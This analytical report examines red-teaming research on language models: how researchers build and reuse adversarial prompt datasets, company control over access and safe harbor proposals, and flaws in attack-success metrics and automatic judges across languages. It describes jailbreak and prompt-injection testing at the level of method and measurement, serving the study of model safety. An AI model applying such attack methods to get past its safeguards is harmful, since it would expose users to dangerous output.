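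Eight of the 22 participants included some human checking. P4 read a sample of answers to get a feel for the model's behavior. P22 hired people on Mechanical Turk to check whether an automatic classifier's judgements were believable, but worried that anonymous workers might rush. Others asked students or colleagues to do the checking. P16 and P20 used a three-level scale from earlier publications. P8 applied a machine judge, then fixed rules, then "human eyes".

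Most participants reported no particular criteria for choosing evaluators. P20, an exception, described evaluators with graduate degrees and good English. Neither qualification makes someone a good judge of hate speech, and studies of annotators' backgrounds suggest that a different group would sometimes have flagged different answers.

BeaverTails had a much more organised system, but its annotators still disagreed often. Ji and colleagues employed more than 70 people with at least a college-level education, and a quality control department reviewed their work. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. When they chose the less harmful of two answers, they agreed only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

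### Short exchanges and missing experts

Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single exchanges, in which someone sends one prompt and the researcher judges one answer. Only P16, P20 and P21 worked on longer conversations, though this count may be slightly low, since P1 also mentioned a paper about red teaming in conversation.

Conversations with chatbots usually last more than one exchange, and some harms develop gradually, as when a companion chatbot keeps pressing a user who has asked it to stop. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which models were more vulnerable after several turns. Researchers can't detect these problems with a dataset of single prompts, however many categories it has.

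Ganguli and colleagues asked attackers for four turns, and most of the resulting conversations had between one and four. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues kept only the opening questions. This was a reasonable simplification for judging question-answer pairs, but anyone who starts from BeaverTails gets single questions whether or not they suit the project. Single exchanges are also cheaper to run and easier to score, so cost may explain much of the preference for them, though the interviews don't establish this.

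None of the participants had worked with experts outside computing on red teaming, although P8 had worked with cognitive scientists on another project and P17 with biologists on drug discovery. P8 said that machines can't reliably judge some categories, such as instructions for making poisons, and that researchers in the humanities and social sciences are more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists are.

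Several participants had faced questions that outside experts could have helped with. P17, who was doing research abroad, struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. P18 asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use damages eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese answer told the user not to worry and to keep using the phone. A lawyer might settle P17's question for one country, and an eye doctor could say which of P18's answers would do more harm.

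This finding probably doesn't extend to all red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues describe a red team for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, that was made up of subject experts. They also interviewed online safety professionals before designing their own task. The 2026 sample consists mostly of academics who publish datasets, and a doctoral student may have neither the money to pay a toxicologist nor a supervisor who would see the value of hiring one.

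### Does a researcher's training explain their approach?

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues distinguish two ways of thinking about red teaming. Twenty participants saw it as a search. There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so these participants cared about a method's attack success rate, how varied its successful prompts were, and whether its cost was reasonable.

P16 and P21 saw red teaming as a form of detection. P16 looked for contradictions in a model's answers, and P21 looked for hate speech. In this approach, researchers decide beforehand what to look for and measure how accurately a system identifies it.

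The researchers attribute the difference to participants' training, and connect the search view with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Participants' stated expertise fits this explanation poorly. Only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning, so at least 16 of the 20 who took the search view described their expertise in other terms. Fourteen named language models or language processing, the field connected with detection, and 12 of them took the search view.

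A narrower comparison supports the explanation better. Many of the 14 mentioned only language models, which people from any branch of AI might study. Going by the participants' profiles, only five named language processing itself. Two of those five took the detection view, compared with none of the other 17. That is a real difference, but expertise is not the same as training, and the difference depends on two people.

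The participants' projects explain the split at least as well as their training does. Someone who studies hate speech in a chatbot has to define hate speech, whatever their training. Someone who wants to show that a new attack works needs a high success rate, because other papers report that number. Benchmarks such as HarmBench encourage this by using the same metric for every team. Participants also didn't always choose methods that matched their taste or training. P8, for example, has a background in machine learning and found rewriting prompts technically uninteresting.

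### How much does the study say about power?

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect their findings with earlier research on data work, including the studies by Miceli and colleagues. But their findings are mostly about how researchers think and what they find difficult. They discuss power mainly in a short passage near the end about the gap between universities and companies, which includes the example of one participant who lost access to a company's models.

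The study didn't measure resources, and it doesn't report what any dataset cost, how long it took or how many people worked on it. When recruiting, the researchers assumed that writing a dataset takes more resources than reusing one. This is very likely true, but they didn't compare the budgets of participants who wrote datasets with the budgets of those who reused them. P19 said that human evaluators are hard to recruit and good automatic judges are expensive, which suggests that money limits how people check answers but doesn't show that a richer team would define harm differently.

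A follow-up study could ask each team for its budget, its staff and the alternatives it considered. If teams with little money reuse datasets while better-funded teams on similar projects write their own, limited resources would be a plausible cause of the reuse. If both groups reuse AdvBench because reviewers expect it, more money would do little to reduce the reuse.

*SafetyPrompts* found that a few institutions make many of these datasets. The five most productive organisations had each contributed to at least 13 of the 144 datasets reviewed, while 101 of the 156 organisations had contributed to only one. Sixteen of the 20 most productive organisations were American. These figures don't measure how often people use the datasets.

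Researchers who build adversarial datasets also have more authority over their data than the workers in most studies of data work. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan worker who disagreed with a definition of hate speech, had to apply it or lose his pay. P7 disagreed with HarmBench's treatment of copyright and deleted a quarter of the dataset's text prompts without asking anybody.

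## How does unequal access to models limit who can test them?

P7 could delete the copyright prompts from HarmBench because he had his own copy. Researchers have no such control over most commercial models. Companies run these models on their own computers, and testers send prompts through accounts that the companies can close.

P9, a doctoral student in the United States who took part in the same interviews, belonged to a laboratory that studied red teaming. This research required the laboratory to generate and assess harmful content, which can look much like misuse to the company that provides the model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that OpenAI flagged the laboratory for breaking the terms of use and banned it from the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

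The study doesn't report whether the laboratory appealed or got its access back. Only one of the 22 participants described a ban, which is too few to estimate how common bans are. The interviewers also looked for people with published work, so they probably missed anyone who gave up red teaming after a ban.

If a company bans a laboratory's account, the laboratory may also lose its way of scoring answers from other companies' models, because many teams use a commercial model as their automatic judge.

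### What a tester needs

| Need | Who controls it |
| --- | --- |
| Access to the model | The developer, unless it has released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it) |
| Computing power | Universities, their funders and the companies that rent out machines |
| Money for queries and judges | Funders, though developers set the prices and sometimes give testers free use |
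| Legal permission | Developers, through their terms of service, and governments, through laws on computer access and copyright |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | The developer |

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester examine all the internal calculations and train the model further.

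Testing also depends on how much time evaluators get. In 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 adversarial prompts to a commercial chatbot. The model alone would give harmful answers to 200 of them, but the company's filter blocks 180 of those before they reach the model. The tester sees 20 harmful answers, an attack success rate of 2%. Without knowing about the filter, the tester can't distinguish a well-trained model from a badly trained one behind a good filter. The difference matters if the company later sells the same model to a business that uses a weaker filter.

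Testing costs also add up quickly. A team that runs 500 prompts five times each on ten models must pay for 25,000 answers, and must pay again if it uses a commercial model to grade them all. P22 mentioned API costs as a reason to care about efficient search methods, so price may influence which questions researchers study.

### Who has the resources, and who makes the data?

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that companies hold the vast majority of the resources for developing leading models, but they don't measure the gap in computing or staff. Birhane and colleagues found that big technology firms had authors on a growing share of highly cited papers, but their data ends in 2019 and covers machine learning in general rather than red teaming.

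Companies are much less dominant in public red-teaming data. Of the 107 datasets and repositories that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, 39 came from academia alone, 34 from academics and companies together, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. Academics helped produce 73 (68%) and companies 53 (50%). These figures can't include the private datasets that companies often use to test their own models.

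The interviews include few people from companies. The researchers invited 16 industry practitioners and three (19%) agreed, compared with 32% of the other 60 people they invited. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be chance. Confidentiality may have led some people to decline, since companies often do their red teaming in secret. But most of the imbalance came from the invitations, which roughly matched the share of datasets made by companies alone.

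Even if academics help make most of the public data, companies influence it through their usage policies and moderation tools, which supply some of the definitions of harm, as in HarmBench. A company can also organise the research itself.

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Amazon ran for ten university teams. Five teams built automated attackers and five built defences for a coding model. Over four tournaments they produced 19,683 conversations about cybersecurity. Amazon supplied the defenders with a model built for the competition, limited each conversation to five exchanges, and required attackers to write in English or readable code. An attack succeeded if Amazon's own code scanner found a vulnerability in the defender's answer. If the scanner found none, three annotators from a pool of 30 people with cybersecurity experience decided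 whether the model had complied with a malicious request.

Few university laboratories could pay for all that. The university teams in Amazon's competition could largely choose how to attack or defend, and their feedback helped Amazon revise the annotators' guidelines. But Amazon chose the subject and set the criteria for winning. Researchers who counted datasets by their makers' affiliations would record this as a joint project, without showing how authority was divided.

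The interview study itself shows how hard it is to separate the two groups. Adriana Alvarado Garcia works at IBM Research, and Ruyuan Wan did the research there as an intern from Pennsylvania State University.

### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, to make two promises to outside testers. They were responding to terms of service that prohibited much of the testing they considered necessary, and were also concerned about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get round technical protections on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how courts would apply either law to someone who only types prompts, and that uncertainty may deter a doctoral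 student from testing.

A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues argued that the company alone should not decide who had acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to do so in their policies at the time.

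Under a technical safe harbor, a company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise genuine research, to offer a transparent appeal when it suspends a tester's account, and to restore accounts it suspended wrongly. The company could also let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

P9's laboratory needed the second promise. A guarantee against lawsuits would not have restored its API access, whereas an appeal might have.

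Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended public-interest researchers. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had found what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. Midjourney gave no refunds, and the artist's costs soon reached hundreds of dollars.

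The researchers and their colleagues also saw people choose milder subjects to avoid trouble. If this is common, fear of a ban affects what adversarial datasets contain as well as how many people make them, because the most dangerous subjects would get the least independent testing. But this evidence comes from informal discussions, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the risks deterred altogether. They also didn't compare the subjects people chose when they had protection with those they chose without it.

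More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the protection's scope ambiguous.

### Why companies restrict access

Companies have a serious reason to block harmful requests, since a tester and a criminal can type the same words. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would not help criminals, because it protects only people who can later show they followed the rules. This argument works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that waits to see how someone uses dangerous instructions may be too late to prevent harm.

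Approval by a university would help with this problem, but it could exclude people who have no institution to vouch for them. The people in the interview study who had made their own datasets included P12, an entrepreneur, and P14, a high school student, and neither would necessarily have such an institution.

Deeper access raises concerns about security and trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can examine a company's safety filters may learn how to defeat them, and that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Companies in other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably be enough for AI companies too,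 but acknowledge that setting them up takes staff time. They based this view on a review of existing practices and literature, and did not test the measures at an AI company.

None of these concerns fully explains a ban on testing that requires only an ordinary account. A harmful answer that any customer can get isn't a trade secret. A company might still fear that publishing the prompt would help people misuse the model, but delayed disclosure is meant to reduce that risk. The company might also want to avoid bad publicity, a possibility Longpre and colleagues raise by comparing AI companies with social media platforms. An outsider who sees only the account suspension can't tell which motive led to it.

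### What outside testers can get in 2026

Protection for people who test models has improved, but it depends heavily on the kind of testing they do. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research that organisations can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it builds on earlier efforts such as the US Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protection against account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and notes that companies could offer both by contract, without a new law.

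In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems. It covers, for example, hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's information, if the attack works at least half the time. It does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI also runs occasional private programmes for particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join.

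Most of the datasets in the interview study would therefore be a poor fit for the public programme. A team that collects hundreds of prompts to compare how often models give hateful or illegal advice is measuring a general tendency, while OpenAI mainly wants reports of specific faults that it can fix. Both aims are reasonable, but by setting the programme's scope, OpenAI influences which problems outsiders have a financial reason to look for.

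The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives outside evaluators a more formal role. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models in addition to the company's own staff. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopaedia article, says a company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

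The code requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code to mean that black-box access with minimal information could meet the lowest of its three standards. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These arrangements help the Commission and the evaluators that companies appoint, but they don't entitle a laboratory like P9's to an account.

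### When a company controls the evidence

Even evaluators with unusually good access may not be free to publish what they see. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have also given it access to models and tokens, the units they use to bill customers.

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data so that it could assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The arrangement illustrates what a company can control after it gives an outsider access, though this was not an adversarial test. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended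 significantly on the missing material.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR described the redactions where it could, but some were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply the full report or the missing information. White's letter repeats METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. Anthropic broadly agreed with these conclusions. White also accepted that the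 redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

The redactions evidently did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

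Companies do not always redact so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is probably more valuable to competitors than most evidence about risk.

The November redactions still limit what other experts can check. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Those are the cases experts would most want to check, but they have to trust METR's judgement instead. METR also needs companies' cooperation for future work, which could discourage it from criticising them, although its published reviews suggest that it has been willing to do so so far.

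### How far do downloadable models help?

When researchers run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, no company can close their account for sending harmful prompts, which was the risk that worried P9's laboratory most. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that outside testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular partly because researchers could run it this way.

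Downloading a model also gives testers white-box access, so they can study what happens inside it or train it further to see whether its safeguards survive. Another team can repeat the experiment on the same file years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model available only through an API. A laboratory can also use a downloaded model to score outputs, and keep doing so if it loses its account with a provider.

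Testing a downloaded model requires hardware, and a large model needs a lot of it. Developers also keep some legal control over the model. The Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. The model would still run, but a university's lawyers might tell its researchers to stop using it.

Downloadable models are a poorer substitute for studying a particular commercial product. In the example with 1,000 prompts, someone with the weights would measure an attack success rate of 20%, while the rate for the filtered chatbot that customers use would be 2%. Someone with only an account would measure the 2% but couldn't see why it was low. A company can measure both rates. If it never releases the weights, outsiders have to test some other model and guess how similar the two are.

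Access to a model's weights doesn't give researchers records of how people use the product. A researcher can invent a long conversation between a lonely teenager and a companion chatbot, but only the company knows how often such conversations happen and how they usually end.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that unequal access explains why red teamers concentrate on technical exploits and neglect people's circumstances. Unequal access may be part of the reason, but most of the neglected work doesn't need white-box access. A team can use a downloaded model or an ordinary account to study long conversations, or ask a toxicologist to check the model's answers about poisons. Yet most participants studied single exchanges. Better access would make their results more informative about commercial products, but it would not by itself give them a reason to ask different questions.

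## Do reused datasets and automatic judges distort safety results?

A tester with full access to a model can still get a misleading result if the dataset contains repeated examples or the automatic judge makes mistakes. Researchers reuse datasets and judges to keep their results comparable, so a single fault can affect many papers.

### Repeated prompts

Suppose an adversarial dataset of 100 prompts contains 60 different requests and 40 rewordings of one other request. A model gives harmful answers to all 40 rewordings and to six of the other prompts. The attack success rate is 46% if each prompt counts once, but only 11% (seven of 61) if each distinct request counts once.

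Repetition can also make a model look safer. If the developer trains the model to refuse the repeated request and changes nothing else, its rate by prompt falls from 46% to 6%, while its rate by request falls only from 11% to 10%.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. Mazeika and colleagues looked for duplicates by hand and with software, and counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, or about one for every nine prompts. That count depends on how finely they separated behaviours, and they were presenting HarmBench as an improvement on AdvBench. Still, an average over all of AdvBench gives some requests much more weight than others.

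Souly and colleagues also found prompts that can't measure what they should. A prompt in one dataset asks for a diagnosis from "these symptoms" without listing any, so even a model with no safeguards can't give a useful answer. A prompt in another asks about cannabis products that are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers. If a judge counts that answer as harmful, the model gets a worse score for behaving normally. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, add that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on obviously alarming wording, which people with harmful intentions would rarely use.

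Rewordings are still useful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that testing only one wording of each request understates how much a model's safety depends on wording. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) support this in *How I Aligned Your Model*, where they put different terms into the same sentence templates. Testing only one version of each template missed about half of the templates that could draw a harmful answer. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from 40 rewordings of a request, as long as they group the results so that the request doesn't count 40 times in the overall rate.

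### Examples chosen to defeat one model

A dataset can also skew comparisons if its makers keep the examples that one model gets wrong. Phang and colleagues studied this with ordinary language tasks rather than harmful prompts.

The researchers started with four existing test sets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two with multiple-choice questions on common sense. For each of 18 models, they made a harder version of every test set. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the text, discarded the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few easy examples remained. Then they ran all 18 models on every version.

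On one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would have given about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank, and the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. When the researchers used a model as the filter, it nearly always fell in the ranking, often by several places, and never rose.

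Stronger filters also kept more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Five people had labelled each example in the two sentence tests, and an example entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. When two of the five chose another label, a model marked wrong may have given the same label as the minority.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a dataset of examples that crowdworkers had written to fool a particular model. In the later rounds, the target model scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. This evidence is more limited because few such datasets exist. In the version published in 2022, Phang and colleagues added a third method, altering existing examples. They reached the same conclusions and advised researchers to "tread carefully".

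Most of the 18 models were older systems that don't write chatbot answers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to safety tests. But makers of safety datasets also select prompts by how models respond. Souly and colleagues, for example, kept only prompts that the leading models refused. This is useful for comparing attacks, because a harmful answer then probably results from the attack, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to how often those models fail when they aren't attacked.

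### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, its true attack success rate is 10%. An automatic judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would flag 90 of the harmful answers and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The tester would then report a rate of 18%, even though half of the flagged answers are harmless.

For this judge, the relationship between the two rates is:

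reported rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.1 × (1 − true rate) = 0.1 + 0.8 × true rate

A second model with a true rate of 2% would get a reported rate of 11.6%. The first model fails five times as often as the second, but its reported rate is only about one and a half times as high. The judge's mistakes cancel out when half the answers are harmful, and above that point the judge understates the harmful rate.

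A tester who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the measured one. Subtracting 0.1 from the measured 0.18 and dividing by 0.8 gives a true rate of 10%. This correction works only if the known error rates also hold for the model and attack being tested.

### Do judges agree with people?

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate each of 1,361 answers. They treated the median rating as the correct score and compared it with the scores from nine automatic judges. Scores ran from 0 for a useless or refused answer to 1 for one that fully helped an attacker. The table shows five of the judges. In the last column, 1 means the judge and the people ranked the attacks in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

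| Judge | Average error in score | Agreement on ranking of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation software | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with a scoring guide | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The search for refusal phrases counted any answer without one as a successful attack. It overstated harm by almost half the scale and tended to rank weak attacks above strong ones. The researchers found that attacks which got past a model's safeguards also tended to make its answers worse, so many answers that weren't refusals were useless. When they tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

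StrongREJECT's makers ran this comparison themselves, and the people rated answers by the quality that StrongREJECT is meant to measure. However, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) also found that StrongREJECT did well. It tested six judges on two English datasets with human labels, using the same general language model for the five judges that need one. On the first dataset, StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% of answers and HarmBench's classifier on 88.3%. A newer judge called JADES did best on both datasets. It agreed with people on 92.3% of answers in the first, though its makers had also created that dataset.

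An automatic judge can report nearly the right attack success rate while misclassifying many answers. On Mu's second dataset, people labelled 73 of 330 answers as successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged about 85, for a success rate of 26% instead of 22%. But about 30 of those 85 were wrong, and the judge missed about 18 real successes. Anyone using the flagged answers to study how models fail would therefore include many that weren't failures.

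*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automatic judges. It includes human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges did only slightly better than guessing. But people labelled only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result doesn't show that judges are close to guessing on ordinary answers.

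Researchers count flagged answers as successes, but people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. This casts doubt on published success rates. Even a fairly good judge can produce a figure like that when harm is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, the judge in the worked example flags nine harmful answers and 99 harmless ones out of every 1,000.

Repeated attempts make this problem worse because researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of counting as a success. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms and found that the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

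Other checks have been more reassuring. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 answers, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 93%. Its mistakes went the other way. The figures imply that it missed about 13 harmful answers and wrongly flagged only one. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two automatic judges and three people scored 80 samples, and the judges' scores matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's.

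Results also depend on which judge a team picks. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) took prompts from 14 datasets, 11 of which already existed, and collected 563,216 answers from 16 models. Agreement among seven judges was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23. On a separate set of 42,899 answers, Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5% as harmful, while StrongREJECT and a judge based on Claude each flagged 25.1%. Two teams could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of about seven for the same answers.

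Jeon and colleagues say that the last two judges flag too many answers, but their evidence is weak because their reference labels describe the prompts, not the answers, and a model can refuse a harmful prompt. Some of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of harm, since Llama Guard sorts answers by a harm taxonomy and StrongREJECT rates how useful they would be to an attacker. The researchers raised agreement to 0.81 by keeping only answers on which the judges mostly agreed, but this discarded 45% of the data. A test built from the remaining answers would be easier to score but would leave out the cases that are hardest to judge.

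*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that disagreement between judges varies with the kind of harm and the criterion they apply, so a single correction may not fix a whole dataset.

### Translated and local prompts

Safety results in English can be a poor guide to other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 200 HarmBench requests into prompts in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1, an open model, gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated prompts. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Language may not explain all of these differences, because the translated prompts also changed some terms in the original requests.

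The researchers then replaced terms in the translated prompts with local groups, institutions or events. This lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models. When the rest of the wording stayed fixed, the local and translated versions drew harmful answers about equally often. But of the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, only 40% to 45% did so in both. Two datasets can therefore give similar averages while revealing different weaknesses.

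A language model chose the local references in that study. People did much more of the work for *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven African languages. It includes translations of 100 English prompts, versions of the same prompts that native speakers adapted to African settings, and 343 new prompts by writers in Nigeria who had not seen the originals.

The adapted prompts exposed more failures even when both versions were in English, so translation can't explain the difference. Attack success rates rose for all nine models compared, including from 3% to 23% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2. But the adapted prompts usually contained more detail, which may have made them harder for reasons unrelated to Africa. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that models failed more often on requests tied to a specific context. This could explain why people's rewrites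 raised the rates while Neuwinger and colleagues' narrower substitutions usually didn't.

Comparisons with the 343 new prompts are less fair, because the researchers discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Phang and colleagues' results suggest that this could put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage, yet it still had the lowest rate of the nine models on the English versions, at 9.3%. The screening probably made the set harder for all nine.

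Misunderstood prompts also make safety hard to measure in these languages. Averaged over 16 models, the attack success rate was only slightly higher in the African languages (17.2%) than in English (15.8%). But refusals were less common (62.7% compared with 78.1%), and answers that neither refused nor helped were more common (20.1% compared with 6.1%). Many of these answers were off-topic, apparently because the model hadn't understood the prompt. A judge that can choose only "harmful" or "safe" would count them as safe, although a later model that understands the language better might comply.

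The judge had trouble with these languages too. GPT-4.1 chose the same label as the majority of three native speakers for 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges did only slightly better in Amharic, at 60% to 63%.

Better translation alone probably won't solve this. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds that translation quality has only a modest effect on safety results. One of its well-translated Bengali prompts was still about a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Writing prompts in the language from the start, as Tattle's Hindi contributors did, can avoid that problem.

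### Why do the faults persist?

Early measurements in a new field are often poor, and researchers improve them as they find mistakes. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. According to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), some researchers were already removing AdvBench's duplicates in 2023. The better automatic judges now agree with people far more closely than searching for refusal phrases did. Judges' mistakes go in both directions, so they don't consistently benefit any one group.

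Unequal resources don't explain very well why researchers use low-quality automatic judges for English. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen attacks on their 313 prompts and score the answers in about 15 minutes for less than $1. Their human labels cost $2,500, which might be too much for a student but not for a funded laboratory.

Cost explains the lack of data in other languages better than ordinary measurement error does. Akinode and colleagues needed two translators and three annotators for almost every language they checked. A shortage of money and native speakers would also keep excluding the same languages, which measurement error would not.

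The authority of established datasets is harder to assess. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and 382 other papers. Researchers were more likely to adopt a benchmark if its makers were prominent, and also if its code ran, but the quality of the code made no clear difference. Only 39% of the code repositories worked without changes. The link with prominence is consistent with an effect of authority, while the link with working code suggests that researchers choose what is convenient. Prominent researchers may also publish earlier or choose more useful topics, which could explain why their benchmarks are used more. A benchmark with good code can still have poor prompts.

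If the problem is ordinary error, researchers should switch datasets once the fault is public and a corrected version is free and easy to run, whoever made the original. If authority matters, they should keep using a faulty dataset from a famous institution for longer than an equally faulty one from an obscure institution. ImageNet's outdated categories stayed in use, but without a similar case from a little-known institution, this doesn't show that prestige was the reason.

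Citation and download records could supply such comparisons, but an experiment would separate the causes better. A funder could give some randomly chosen teams money for human labels and native-speaking prompt writers. A conference could promise a second group that reviewers would not expect results on AdvBench or HarmBench, and a third group could just be told about the datasets' faults. If only the money changed what teams did, a lack of resources would be the main obstacle, while a change from the promise alone would mean that the authority of the old datasets mattered more. If telling teams about the faults worked just as well, neither resources nor authority would be needed to explain why the faults had lasted.

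## What changes when affected people help build a dataset?

Paying native speakers to write prompts would fill some gaps in safety datasets, but somebody else could still decide what counts as harm. Tattle tried to give its contributors a say in that decision too. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed the group from April to December 2024, mostly through Slack and online meetings because its staff work remotely. They also conducted 12 interviews with contributors and staff.

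The lead researcher took part in the work she studied. She helped Tattle define the two kinds of harm in its Hindi benchmark, refine its methods for writing prompts, and develop principles for paying contributors and governing the data. Tattle also commented on a draft of the study. This collaboration gave the researchers a close view of problems that would not be visible in the finished dataset, but it also means they are not neutral judges of how well the project went.

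### A list of abusive words

Tattle had developed its approach while building Uli, a browser plug-in that responds to online abuse of women and LGBTQIA+ people. For *The Uli Dataset* (2023), South Asian experts from these groups labelled tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English by answering three questions about gendered abuse.

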